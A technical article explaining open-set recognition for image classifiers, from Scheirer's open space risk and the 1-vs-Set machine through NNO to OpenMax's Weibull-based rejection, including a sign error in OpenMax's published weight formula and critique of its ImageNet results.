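# Open-set recognition in deep networks: from OpenMax to reciprocal-point learning

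## What open-set recognition means and why softmax falls short

Open-set recognition is a machine learning problem, studied mostly on images, in which a classifier must identify inputs from the classes it was trained on and reject inputs from any other class. An ordinary classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can only answer "cat" or "dog", so it gives a photograph of a horse one of those labels, often with high probability. Better accuracy on cats and dogs does not solve this, because neither label is correct for a horse. An open-set classifier can also answer "unknown", but it is difficult to determine when it should do so without any horses in the training data.

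Cats and dogs are the known classes here, which means the system has labelled training examples of them and must recognise them. The horse belongs to an unknown class, which is absent from training but appears at test time and should get the answer "unknown". Known unknowns, a middle group, are training examples from outside the known classes, such as assorted pictures of birds and cars, that stand in for whatever may turn up later. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) separates all of these from classes for which the system has no pictures but does have a description, such as a list of attributes. Zero-shot learning handles that case. In open-set recognition, the system has neither pictures nor descriptions of the unknown classes, and Geng and colleagues think this probably makes it the harder problem.

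Training an "other" class on the known unknowns can help, but as Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced OpenMax, one can never train on all possible unknown classes.

An older idea is to let a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure, for instance on a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog. Geng and colleagues note that this setting still assumes every input belongs to some known class. That assumption fails for a horse, which has no correct label if the only known classes are cat and dog.

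### Open space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. Earlier work, mostly on faces, had addressed how to evaluate open-set systems without defining the problem itself. Scheirer and colleagues criticized the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time, which separates two sets of points with a plane placed as far as possible from both. Each side of the plane extends without limit, so an SVM trained to tell dogs from birds and frogs labels everything on the dog side "dog", even a raccoon far from every dog in the training set.

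The definition puts a number on that excess. Treat each image as a point *x* in a space of *d* measurements. Let *f(x)* be 1 where the classifier recognises the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let *O* be the open space, the region far from any known data, and let *S* be a ball large enough to hold both *O* and all the positive training examples. The open space risk is then

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S} f(x)\,dx}$$

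The numerator is the volume of open space that the classifier labels as the class, and the denominator is the total volume it labels as the class. A value of 0 means the classifier accepts nothing far from its training data, and a value near 1 means almost everything it would accept is far from that data.

The formula uses volume in place of probability because nobody knows where inputs from unknown classes will fall. Scheirer and colleagues relied on the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. A constant probability spread over infinite space does not add up to 1, so the formula uses the bounded ball and the ratio. They offered it as one possibility among several.

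A classifier could get a tiny open space risk by accepting only points that sit almost on top of its training examples, and it would then reject most new dogs too. So the objective has a second term:

$$\arg\min_f \;\{\,R_O(f)+\lambda_r\,R_E(f)\,\}$$

Here *R_E* is the empirical risk, the error on the training data, and the constant *λ_r* sets the weight of that error relative to the open space risk. Under this definition, open-set recognition means finding the function *f* that minimizes the sum.

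Scheirer and colleagues drew a ball of radius *r_y* around the training data and a larger ball of radius *r_o* around that, and counted everything between the two as open space. In *d* dimensions, a half-space then has a risk of roughly 1 − (*r_y*/*r_o*)^*d*. In three dimensions, with the outer ball ten times as wide as the inner one, the risk is 99.9%. One of their image descriptors had 3,780 dimensions. For that many, the formula gives a risk within one part in 10^16 of 1 even when the outer ball is only 1% wider than the inner one. Almost all of the volume in such a space is open space, which is a reason to be cautious about SVMs. It also makes the risk a poor way to compare classifiers there, since most acceptance regions that spread a little past the data score close to 1.

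The definition depends on what counts as "far" from the training data, which requires a space and a distance measure. The 2013 paper specified neither in general, so later methods had to choose them. The choice of space matters because shifting a photograph of a dog by a few pixels may move it a long way in pixel space but only slightly in a space of more abstract measurements. Defining open space as everything outside the true region of the class does not help, because finding that region is the recognition problem itself. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, identifies the practical challenge as choosing an *O* for which the risk is computable.

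Researchers have filled the gap in different ways. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that defining open space using balls around training points suits only a few shallow models. For deep networks, it instead defines open space by how weakly an input activates the network's output compared with the training samples. A claim that a method limits open space risk therefore depends on the chosen space and definition of "far", and may not hold under others.

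### From a slab to a distance from the class mean

The 2013 paper proposed the 1-vs-Set machine, which keeps the SVM's plane and adds a second one parallel to it, on the far side of the positive examples. An input is classified as a dog only if it falls in the slab between the two planes. Training starts with the planes just touching the outermost positive examples, then moves them greedily from one training score to the next to minimize the sum of open space risk and training error.

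Computing the ratio of volumes was impractical, so Scheirer and colleagues replaced it with a simpler penalty. Its core is *w/δ* + *δ/w*, where *w* is the width of the slab and *δ* is the width needed to hold all the positive examples. Two optional terms account for the space next to each plane. *w/δ* grows as the slab widens and *δ/w* grows as it narrows, so their sum is smallest when *w* equals *δ*. Errors on the training set then make the slab wider or narrower.

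They tested the 1-vs-Set machine on classes from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, with negative test images from the much larger ImageNet. In one set-up, they trained it on 70 images of a single class plus 14 from each of five other classes. They then tested it on 30 images of that class and 435 images from 87 others, most of them unseen in training. The 1-vs-Set machine had a higher F-measure (a score built from precision and recall) than ordinary linear SVMs, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one comparison. However, the task was to pick out one class at a time, not to name one of many classes or reject them all.

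*Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that a slab is bounded in one direction but infinite in all the others, so open space risk remains. Scheirer and colleagues had argued that the risk of a thin slab goes to zero, because the slab takes up a vanishing share of an ever larger ball. That share does vanish, but their own formula measures risk against the volume that the classifier accepts. By that measure, a slab is about as bad as a half-space, since nearly all of it also lies far from the data. OpenMax inherited mainly the definition that came with the 1-vs-Set machine.

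*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (2014), by Scheirer, Lalit Jain and Boult, bounded the region on every side. Its central idea is the compact abating probability (CAP), an estimate of class membership that falls ("abates") as a point moves away from known data toward open space. The paper defines open space as the part of *S* that lies outside every ball of radius *r* around a training example. The method then applies a threshold to the probability. If the probability decays in every direction, the region above the threshold is bounded, and a high enough threshold keeps all of it out of open space.

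The same paper built a classifier on this, the Weibull-calibrated SVM or W-SVM. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. This theory suits rejection decisions because they occur at the edge of a class, where a model of the typical member is of little use. The Weibull distribution is one of the distributions that such extremes follow. The web page of Boult's laboratory at the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs (UCCS) describes the W-SVM as a combination of three parts: a probability that the input belongs to the class, a probability that it does not belong to the others, and a model fitted to the one class alone. A related classifier from Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), the P_I-SVM, requires less computation and uses only the first part. OpenMax took both the decaying probability and the Weibull fit from this work.

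The cost was a problem. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, objected that calibrating an SVM separately for each class does not scale, and that such a system cannot easily take in new classes later. They went back to something much simpler, the nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and gives a new input the label of the closest average. Their Nearest Non-Outlier method (NNO) adds a cut-off. After a learned linear transformation *W*, the score for class *i* with mean *μ_i* is

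$$f_i(x)=Z\left(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\lVert W^{\top}x-W^{\top}\mu_i\rVert\right)$$

where *Z* is a normalising constant and *τ* is the cut-off distance. The score has the shape of a tent, with its peak at the class mean, and it reaches zero at distance *τ*. When an input lies outside every tent, the answer is "unknown".

Two theorems support this. One shows that a weighted sum of CAP models, with no negative weights, still has a threshold at which open space risk is zero. The other shows that controlling open space risk in a linearly transformed space also controls it in the original space, though a small risk left in the transformed space may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions dropped. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that at the zero-risk threshold, the classifier may have little or no ability to generalise. A classifier can meet this guarantee by rejecting nearly everything, so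 a more useful measure is how many known examples it accepts at a threshold that also rejects unknown ones.

On their largest test, with 500 ImageNet classes in training and another 500 appearing only at test time, they reported an improvement of almost 74% for NNO over the plain nearest-class-mean classifier. That baseline could not reject any image, so it necessarily got every unknown one wrong. The comparison with the 1-vs-Set machine is more informative, and its results were mixed. 1-vs-Set did slightly better with 50 known classes, and NNO did better with 200. Both methods used hand-designed image descriptors. OpenMax kept NNO's class means and distances but computed them from a deep network's scores, and it replaced the single *τ* with a separate Weibull fit for each class.

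### Why softmax has to pick a known class

A deep network classifies in two steps. Its layers turn the image into a vector of features, and a final layer turns the features into one score per known class. These scores are the logits. (The OpenMax paper calls the vector of logits the activation vector.) Softmax then turns the logits *z_1* to *z_N* into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{z_j}}$$

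Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and a photograph gets the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for rabbit.

Now suppose the network is shown a horse, which belongs to none of the three classes. Softmax cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The three probabilities must sum to 1, so at least one is 1/3 or more, whatever the logits are. This would be tolerable if horses reliably got about 1/3 for every class, but they need not, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give exactly the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before, so an image with almost no support for any class can get the same probabilities as a passable cat. The absolute level of the logits might have distinguished the two, but softmax discards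 it.

Along some directions in feature space, softmax can also become more confident as an input moves further from the training data, whereas an abating probability would fall. The logits are a linear function of the features, plus a constant for each class. If we ignore the constants, making the feature vector behind the logits 2, 1 and 0 five times as long changes the logits to 10, 5 and 0. The probability of "cat" then rises from 0.67 to 0.993. At ten times the original length, it is 0.99995.

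The nearest-class-mean classifier has the same problem when softmax normalises its distances. Bendale and Boult noticed that a point far from all the class means then gets a probability near 1 for the nearest class. They attributed this to the normalisation, because dividing by a sum over the known classes means assuming there are no others.

This shows that the region where softmax is confident has no outer edge, but not how often a photograph of a real horse will land far out in it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) showed in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* that images can reach such regions. They generated some images with an evolutionary algorithm and others by gradient ascent on the pixels, which repeatedly makes small changes that each raise the score of a chosen class. The resulting "fooling images" are mostly unrecognisable to people, yet networks assign them to specific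 classes with near certainty.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* gives a likely explanation for how fooling images get high softmax scores. The softmax probability of "baseball" rises when the baseball logit goes up, but also when the other logits go down, because that shrinks the denominator. Many fooling images do have very low logits across wide ranges of classes. Real baseball images also give some support to related classes, in a pattern that fooling images lack, and OpenMax uses this difference.

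An adversarial image is an ordinary photograph changed too slightly for a person to notice, so it stays close to real data in pixel space. Fooling images can be far from real data, which makes them a much better fit for the idea of open space. They are strong evidence that high confidence doesn't imply familiarity. But because someone had to search for them, they are weak evidence about how a network responds to an unfamiliar object it encounters by chance, such as a horse in front of a camera.

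### Thresholding the maximum softmax probability

An obvious fix is to keep softmax and reject any input whose largest probability, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), falls below a threshold. The photograph above has an MSP of 0.67, so this method would accept it as a cat at a threshold of 0.5 and reject it at 0.8. The method needs no retraining and almost no extra computation.

Bendale and Boult found that thresholding the softmax probability helps a little, but called it a relatively weak tool. In their view, it rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, and only a small fraction of unknown inputs produce uncertain predictions. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey of steps toward open-world recognition, likewise states that "uncertain is not unknown". OpenMax still keeps a threshold on its final probability, because a test of distance alone could accept some unknown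 inputs. For example, a shark species missing from the training data may produce a pattern of logits similar to that of a known shark, but weaker.

The theoretical objection to MSP is sound because rejecting inputs with low maximum probability does not bound the accepted region, just as rejecting points close to an SVM's plane does not bound the half-space behind it. The strength of the practical objection depends on the images and the network. Bendale and Boult tested MSP on AlexNet, which has about 57% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, and their test set had as many fooling images as real photographs of unknown classes. A rule with unlimited open space risk can still do well if ordinary images of unknown classes rarely fall in the part of the accepted region far from the training data.

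Researchers in a separate line of work viewed maximum softmax probability (MSP) more favorably. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported that correctly classified examples tend to have a higher MSP than misclassified examples and inputs from a different distribution. They proposed MSP as a baseline for later methods. The research that followed is called out-of-distribution detection, and many of its methods compete directly with those from open-set recognition.

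Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection are similar enough to share methods, but they define success differently. Suppose a system accepts a photograph of a dog as known and labels it "cat". In out-of-distribution detection this is correct, because the dog comes from the training distribution. In open-set recognition it is a mistake, because the system must also label known examples correctly. Both tasks require the system to reject an image from an unknown class, such as a horse. A method can therefore get better at detecting unknowns without the system getting better at classifying known examples, and some open-set measures, such as the open-set classification rate (OSCR), are designed to detect this.

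### F-measure and AUROC

Accuracy is a poor guide when the inputs to reject greatly outnumber those to recognise. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that finds only one of 100 positive images but correctly rejects all 100,000 negative ones, which makes it 99.9% accurate but useless. The early open-set papers instead used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted inputs that are correct) and recall (the share of positive inputs that the classifier finds). The classifier in the example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01, so its F-measure is about 0.02.

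An F-measure is computed at a single threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can make a good scoring function look bad. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random known example scores higher than a random unknown one, with 50% for chance and 100% for perfect separation.

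## How OpenMax estimates the probability of an unknown class

OpenMax replaces the softmax step of a trained network without changing the network's weights. It adds class 0, which stands for "unknown", and computes a probability for it alongside the known classes. Bendale and Boult divide the method into a calibration stage, which runs once over the training images, and an inference stage, which runs on each new image.

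### Calibration: a mean activation vector for each class

Calibration begins by running the training images through the network and recording the activation vector of each one. With 1,000 known classes, that vector is a list of 1,000 logits. OpenMax then discards every image that the network misclassified and averages the vectors of the remaining images in each class. If class *j* has *n_j* correctly classified images, its mean activation vector (MAV) is

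$$\mu_j=\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n_j} v(x_{i,j})$$

where *v(x_{i,j})* is the activation vector of the *i*-th image. The documentation of the code that Bendale and Boult released uses an ImageNet class with 1,300 training images as an example. AlexNet classified 1,224 of them correctly, so the mean leaves out the other 76. Some misclassified images contain more than one object. One image labelled "agama", a kind of lizard, also has a jeep in it, and "jeep" gets the highest score. Including many such images would pull the agama mean toward the pattern for jeeps.

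The software in these experiments ran AlexNet on ten crops of each image. Bendale and Boult calibrated each crop position separately, which required 10,000 means for 1,000 classes. At test time, they averaged the OpenMax probabilities over the ten crops.

OpenMax uses activation vectors, although softmax outputs are the more obvious choice. It grew out of meta-recognition, which means predicting from a recognition system's own scores whether its answer is wrong. In 2011, Scheirer, Boult and two colleagues applied extreme value theory to the final scores of such systems. Bendale and Boult argue that this does not carry over to softmax outputs, because softmax is designed to rescale them to follow a logistic distribution, so a fit to their extremes has little meaning. Using the logit of a single class would not work either, because fooling images also score highly there.

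The whole vector of logits holds more information than the highest logit alone. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead", but it also raises the logits for "great white shark" and, to some extent, whales and other large fish. It barely raises the logits for birds or baseballs. The mean activation vector for the hammerhead class records this pattern, so an input that raises the "hammerhead" logit without the rest of the pattern is far from the mean. Bendale and Boult hypothesize that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern.

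A single mean could be too crude for a class that looks very different from different angles, such as a shark seen from the side or with its jaws open toward the camera. Bendale and Boult argue that different sharks look alike when seen from the same view, so the relative activations of related classes should vary much less with the view than the pixels do. They are less sure about context, since a baseball on a desk may activate different related classes than a baseball leaving a pitcher's hand. They suggest using several means per class as future work.

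### Fitting a Weibull distribution to the largest distances

OpenMax next measures how far each correctly classified training image lies from the mean of its class. NNO, the earlier method, compared such distances with one cut-off for all classes, which was reasonable because a learned transformation had first put the classes on a common scale. OpenMax uses logits that have not been transformed this way, so a distance of 12 might be ordinary in a class with varied images but extreme in a class with similar images. It therefore fits a separate model of unusually large distances for each class.

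Extreme value theory suggests a shape for that model. Suppose we draw many large samples of distances and keep only the largest value from each. If the distribution of these maxima converges after rescaling, its limit must belong to one of three families, almost regardless of how the individual distances are distributed. The normal distribution plays a similar role for averages. When the distances have an upper bound, the limit is of the Weibull type. Because of this result, OpenMax can model the edge of a class without knowing the class's overall shape.

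However, the theorem only loosely matches what OpenMax does. The theorem describes how the largest value varies from sample to sample, while OpenMax has one sample of distances per class and fits the 20 largest values in it. The theory is a good reason to try a Weibull, but it does not guarantee that the fitted curve is right for a given class.

OpenMax leaves the fitting to *libMR*, a meta-recognition library, whose FitHigh function handles large values. The fit gives class *j* a shift *τ_j* (unrelated to the cut-off *τ* in NNO), a scale *λ_j* and a shape *κ_j*. An input at distance *d* from the class mean then has the outlier probability

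$$F_j(d)=1-\exp\left(-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right)$$

when *d* is greater than *τ_j*, and 0 otherwise. This is the Weibull cumulative distribution function (CDF), the probability that a Weibull-distributed value falls below *d*. Take a class with *τ* = 10, *λ* = 4 and *κ* = 2. At a distance of 11 the outlier probability is 0.06, at 14 it is 0.63, and at 18 it is 0.98. The class has no hard border, but the probability climbs from almost nothing to near certainty over a fairly short range.

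In the class with 1,224 usable images, the 20 largest distances come from the outermost 1.6%, so typical members of the class should get an outlier probability near zero. When Bendale and Boult fitted more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but it also rejected more images of known classes, and the F-measure fell. A longer tail includes distances that are normal for the class, so images at those distances get a higher outlier probability.

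Using the 20 largest distances may not suit smaller datasets. In a class with only 50 training images, they would come from 40% of the images, which is hardly a tail. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), who propose *MetaMax* as an alternative to OpenMax, add that when data are limited, the largest distances may misrepresent the class and make the Weibull model less accurate.

To measure distance, Bendale and Boult used a weighted combination of Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In principle, cosine distance alone would leave the accepted region unbounded, because a vector ten times as long as the class mean but pointing in the same direction has a cosine distance of zero. Adding Euclidean distance bounds the region. In practice, the combination performed only marginally better than either distance alone.

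### Inference: moving part of the logits to class 0

For a new image, OpenMax ranks the known classes by their logits and revises only the *α* largest. Let *s(i)* be the class with the *i*-th largest logit. OpenMax measures the distance *d_{s(i)}* from the image's activation vector to the mean of that class, looks up the outlier probability, and computes a weight:

$$\omega_{s(i)}=1-r_i\,F_{s(i)}(d_{s(i)}),\qquad r_i=\frac{\alpha+1-i}{\alpha}$$

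Classes outside the top *α* keep a weight of 1. The rank factor *r_i* is 1 for the top class and shrinks in equal steps for the ones below. (This is the form that works in practice. The published algorithm has a different formula, discussed below.) Each class keeps its weight's share of its logit, and class 0 collects everything that the others lose:

$$\hat v_j=\omega_j v_j,\qquad \hat v_0=\sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j(1-\omega_j)$$

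Softmax over classes 0 to *N* then turns the revised logits into probabilities. OpenMax labels the input "unknown" if class 0 has the largest probability, or if the largest probability is below a threshold *ε*.

Suppose a network has three known classes, an image gets the logits 6, 3 and 1, and *α* is 2, which makes the rank factors 1 and 0.5. Ordinary softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that the image is far from the means of both top classes, with outlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Class 1 has a weight of 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.1, which reduces its logit from 6 to 0.6. Class 2 has a weight of 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, which reduces its logit from 3 to 1.8. Class 3's logit stays at 1. The removed amounts, 5.4 and 1.2, give class 0, the unknown class, a logit of 6.6 and a probability of about 0.99.

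A second image with the same logits could lie close to the mean of class 1 if images of that class normally produce this pattern. With outlier probabilities of 0.05 and 0.3, its logits lose only 0.75 in total, and class 1 keeps a probability of 0.94.

| Class | Logit | Softmax | Revised logit (distant image) | OpenMax (distant image) | Revised logit (typical image) | OpenMax (typical image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
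| 1 | 6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.002 | 5.7 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.008 | 2.55 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0 (unknown) | none | none | 6.6 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.01 |

The revised logits still add up to 10 in both cases because OpenMax only redistributes activation. For the distant image, class 2 now ranks above class 1 among the known classes. Such changes of order are common with OpenMax, and sometimes a lower-ranked known class gains probability because the top-ranked class has lost so much activation.

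Softmax exponentiates the activations after OpenMax has moved part of them to the unknown class (class 0), so the switch from "known" to "unknown" is abrupt. For example, if the outlier probability of class 2 stays at 0.3 while that of class 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the softmax probability of class 1 falls from 0.53 to 0.13 and that of class 0 rises from 0.25 to 0.68.

The rank factors are needed because a low-ranked class gives poor evidence of whether an image is unknown. An ordinary photograph of a dog may be an outlier among cats without showing an unknown animal. Bendale and Boult expect the outlier probability to be meaningful only for the few top-ranked classes, so the factors make the lower ones count for less. Small outlier probabilities can still add up across classes. With *α* = 10, the factors sum to 5.5. If ten classes all have a logit of 5 and an outlier probability of only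 0.3, class 0 receives 8.25, while none of the ten keeps more than 4.85. OpenMax would call this image unknown even though it is unlikely to be an outlier for any of the ten classes.

In the ImageNet experiments, the best value of *α* was 10. Smaller values lowered the F-measure, and larger ones brought almost no gain, probably because the lower-ranked logits are too small to affect the result.

OpenMax therefore has three settings to choose: the tail size, *α* and *ε*. Bendale and Boult suggest a grid search on training images plus a sample of images from outside the known classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes tuning on a validation set with both seen and unseen examples. OpenMax needs no unknown images to train the network or fit the Weibull models, but the usual way of tuning it does, and its settings may depend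 on which unknown images the user has. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* (2026), a method for identifying WiFi devices by their radio signals, chooses the final threshold using only accuracy on known devices.

### The formula in the published algorithm

The weight in the published Algorithm 2 of Bendale and Boult is

$$\omega_{s(i)}(x)=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x-\tau_{s(i)}\rVert}{\lambda_{s(i)}}\right)^{\kappa_{s(i)}}\right)$$

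This cannot be the intended formula. As the distance grows, the exponential goes to 0 and the weight goes to 1, so a distant input keeps its whole score, while an input close to the class mean loses most of it. The accompanying text describes the exponential factor as the Weibull CDF, which rises with distance, but the exponential is actually 1 minus the CDF.

Applying the printed formula to the example above reverses the result. The image with outlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 keeps a probability of 0.93 for class 1, while the image with 0.05 and 0.3, which should be the safe case, drops to 0.37.

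The rank factor also looks wrong, though the effects are less serious. For *α* = 2, (*α* − *i*)/*α* gives 0.5 for the top class and 0 for the second, so the second class would never change. For *α* = 1, the method would do nothing. The difference is much smaller at *α* = 10, where the top class gets a factor of 0.9 instead of the 1 it gets in the working form. The printed formula also subtracts the shift *τ* from *x* itself, not from the distance between the input and the class mean, as the text describes.

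The version Bendale and Boult published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2016 has the same uncorrected formula. Their examples, however, fit the working form. A real baseball photograph has a probability of 0.94 under both softmax and OpenMax, while a fooling image for "baseball" goes from 1.0 under softmax to 0.00 under OpenMax. If the fooling image lay far from the baseball mean, the printed formula would have left its score nearly unchanged.

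The two versions also share a proof that has the direction reversed. Bendale and Boult correctly state that the Weibull probability increases with distance, but then conclude that 1 − *ω* decreases. Since 1 − *ω* is the share of a logit that goes to class 0, this would make distant images look less unknown than close ones. Perhaps they used *ω* for the probability of being an outlier in the proof, and for the share that a class keeps in the algorithm.

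Working code is a better guide to the weights than the formula. The documentation for the released OpenMax package describes the means, the distances and the 20-value fit, but the details of the weights are in the scripts. *OpenNet*, a code package by Hassen and Chan (2020), calls the *libMR* library from that release and computes each weight as 1 minus the product of the outlier score and the rank factor. The rank factor is (*α* + 1 − *i*)/*α*, which gives the values 1 and 0.5 in the worked example.

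Later papers have often copied the error. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the exponential and the rank factor. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (Yoshihashi, You and colleagues, 2018) first writes the weight correctly, as 1 minus a rank factor times the Weibull CDF, but on the next line expands the CDF as the bare exponential. Lyu and colleagues use the same exponential with a logit in place of the distance, and also call it the CDF. *C$^2$T-OpenMax* describes the step correctly, though only in words, saying that the outlier weight discounts the score of a known class and the unknown class receives what was removed. The experiments in these papers did not necessarily use the wrong formula, since their code may well have followed the working version. However, someone who implements OpenMax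 from the published equations will build a detector that keeps more of the known-class scores for outliers than for typical inputs.

Even correct implementations differ. *OpenNet* sets the logits of all classes outside the top *α* to 0, whereas Algorithm 2 leaves them unchanged. *OpenNet* also uses a default *α* of 4 and applies no threshold *ε* when it picks a class. pytorch-ood's OpenMax detector has a default tail size of 25 and returns the output for class 0 as a single outlier score, which suits AUROC-based tests. Two papers that report a result for "OpenMax" may therefore have used somewhat different methods.

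### What Theorem 1 guarantees

The main theoretical claim for OpenMax is that, unlike softmax, it does not accept inputs arbitrarily far from the training data. Bendale and Boult state in Theorem 1 that a network with OpenMax is formally an open-set recognition function, meaning that a threshold on the probability of "unknown" keeps open space risk under control. Their short proof starts from the Weibull models, each of which yields a compact abating probability, one that falls with distance from the class mean. Two theorems from their earlier work on NNO, on weighted sums and transformed spaces, are then meant to extend this property to the OpenMax probability.

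With the sign corrected, one can check much of the claim directly. Suppose *α* is at least 2, the *α* largest logits are all positive, and each of those classes has an outlier probability above 2/3. Class 0 then receives more than two thirds of the largest logit and more than one third of the second largest. The sum exceeds the second-largest logit, so class 0 outscores every class ranked second or lower. It also outscores the top class, which keeps less than a third of its own logit, so OpenMax must answer "unknown". Any image that OpenMax accepts must therefore lie within a finite distance of the mean of at least one of its top-ranked classes, as the theorem states.

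The condition that logits be positive matters because the earlier theorem on weighted sums requires nonnegative weights, and in OpenMax the logits act as the weights. For example, with logits of −8, −9 and −10 and the earlier outlier probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, OpenMax multiplies −8 by 0.1, which raises it to −0.8. The second class's logit rises to −5.4, while class 0 gets −10.8. Class 1 then has a probability of 0.99, even though both Weibull models give the image a high probability of being an outlier. Moving further in this direction does not change the result, so the accepted region is unbounded there.

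It is hard to say how often this happens. The largest of 1,000 logits is probably positive for most photographs, but training with softmax does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about the level of the logits that the paper does not state.

A more practical limitation is that OpenMax bounds the accepted region only in the space of activation vectors. An activation vector retains little of the information in an image, so many very different images can have nearly the same one. If a photograph of an unfamiliar object maps close to the mean for "hammerhead", OpenMax gives it an outlier probability near zero and accepts it as a hammerhead. The theorem does not rule this out, because the photograph's activation vector is not in open space.

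Yoshihashi and colleagues explain why such overlaps are likely. Training a network to tell the known classes apart does not require it to preserve other information about the input. The network can discard a detail before the logits if it doesn't help separate sharks from baseballs, even if that detail would reveal an unfamiliar object. They conclude that activation vectors are not enough to test whether an input belongs to a class, and add features from a network that also learns to reconstruct its input.

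Bendale and Boult expected OpenMax to miss unknown classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones, such as a new species of shark, unless thresholding at *ε* rejects them. An object too small for the network to distinguish well can cause the same problem.

The same limit applies to adversarial images. Bendale and Boult argue that OpenMax is harder to attack because an image must produce the right relative scores for the 999 other classes as well as a high score for the target. In one example, nearly invisible changes to a photograph of a hammerhead made AlexNet label it "scuba diver". OpenMax gave "unknown" a probability of 0.49 and rejected the image. After a slight blur, it recognised the hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. Bendale and Boult would have expected OpenMax to accept the wrong label if the attacker had aimed for "great white shark", whose mean activation vector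 is much closer to the hammerhead pattern.

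## OpenMax's results, weaknesses and successors

### The ImageNet experiment

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a publicly available AlexNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet 2012. Their test set had 80,000 images, including 50,000 of known classes from the ImageNet 2012 validation set. Another 15,000 were photographs from about 360 classes that ImageNet's organisers had used in 2010 and dropped by 2012. The remaining 15,000 were fooling images made by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 15 for each known class. "Unknown" was the correct answer for the dropped classes and the fooling images.

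OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. The paper also gives these gains as 4.3% and 12.3%, which are percentage points of accuracy on this particular mixture of 80,000 images.

The plain network cannot reject images, so it got all 30,000 unknown and fooling images wrong. If AlexNet's reported accuracy of 57.1% held for the validation images, it got about 28,550 of those right, or 36% of the whole test set. On that assumption, the paper's counts imply accuracies of about 44% for thresholded softmax and 48% for OpenMax. Rejecting every image would have scored 37.5%, slightly more than the plain network.

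Bendale and Boult preferred the F-measure. They counted correctly labelled validation images as true positives, wrongly labelled ones as false positives, and accepted unknown or fooling images as false negatives. Accepted unknowns are usually called false positives, but the F-measure weights both kinds of error equally, so the names don't affect the result.

OpenMax reached an F-measure of 0.595, compared with 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set machine that used the same network's logits. The 1-vs-Set machine was a weak baseline. By the same definition, AlexNet would get about 0.53 without rejecting any images, so adding the slab did more harm than good. OpenMax's gain over thresholded softmax, a more useful comparison, was much smaller.

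### Fooling images and real photographs

Much of that gain probably came from the fooling images. Bendale and Boult plotted the results for fooling images and real unknown classes separately but gave no separate counts. In their supplement, they described fooling rejection as "much stronger than open set rejection", because many of the dropped 2010 classes closely resemble a class that remained in 2012. For example, the 2012 classes included "streetcar" but not "subway train". Softmax labelled a subway train "streetcar" with a probability of 0.52, and OpenMax gave the same wrong label a probability of 0.64.

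Fooling images are also an unusually favourable test for OpenMax. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that softmax would classify with high confidence, so a softmax threshold is almost bound to fail on them, but nobody had searched for images that would get past OpenMax. OpenMax could have achieved the gain of 3,450 by rejecting an extra 23% of the fooling images and only matching thresholded softmax on everything else. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax also did better on real unknown classes, but the headline figure is poor evidence of how much better.

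OpenMax also made new mistakes on known classes. Softmax correctly labelled a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax rejected it. OpenMax also changed a correct "police van" label to "ambulance". Bendale and Boult call the overall loss on known classes modest. Some of the rejections did not discard a correct label, because OpenMax often rejected images that the network had misclassified, especially those with several objects.

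OpenMax outperformed thresholded softmax at every tail size in the supplement, from 10 to 50. The plots of F-measure against tail size cover a range of only 0.53 to 0.60, and the plain network scores near the bottom of that range. On this test, the choice of distance measure made only a marginal difference and mattered less than whether the system could reject inputs at all.

### Weaknesses of the design

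Most of OpenMax's misclassifications were between fine-grained categories, which is consistent with Bendale and Boult's expectation that it would struggle with close relatives of known classes. They also conceded that representing each class by a single mean may be too simple.

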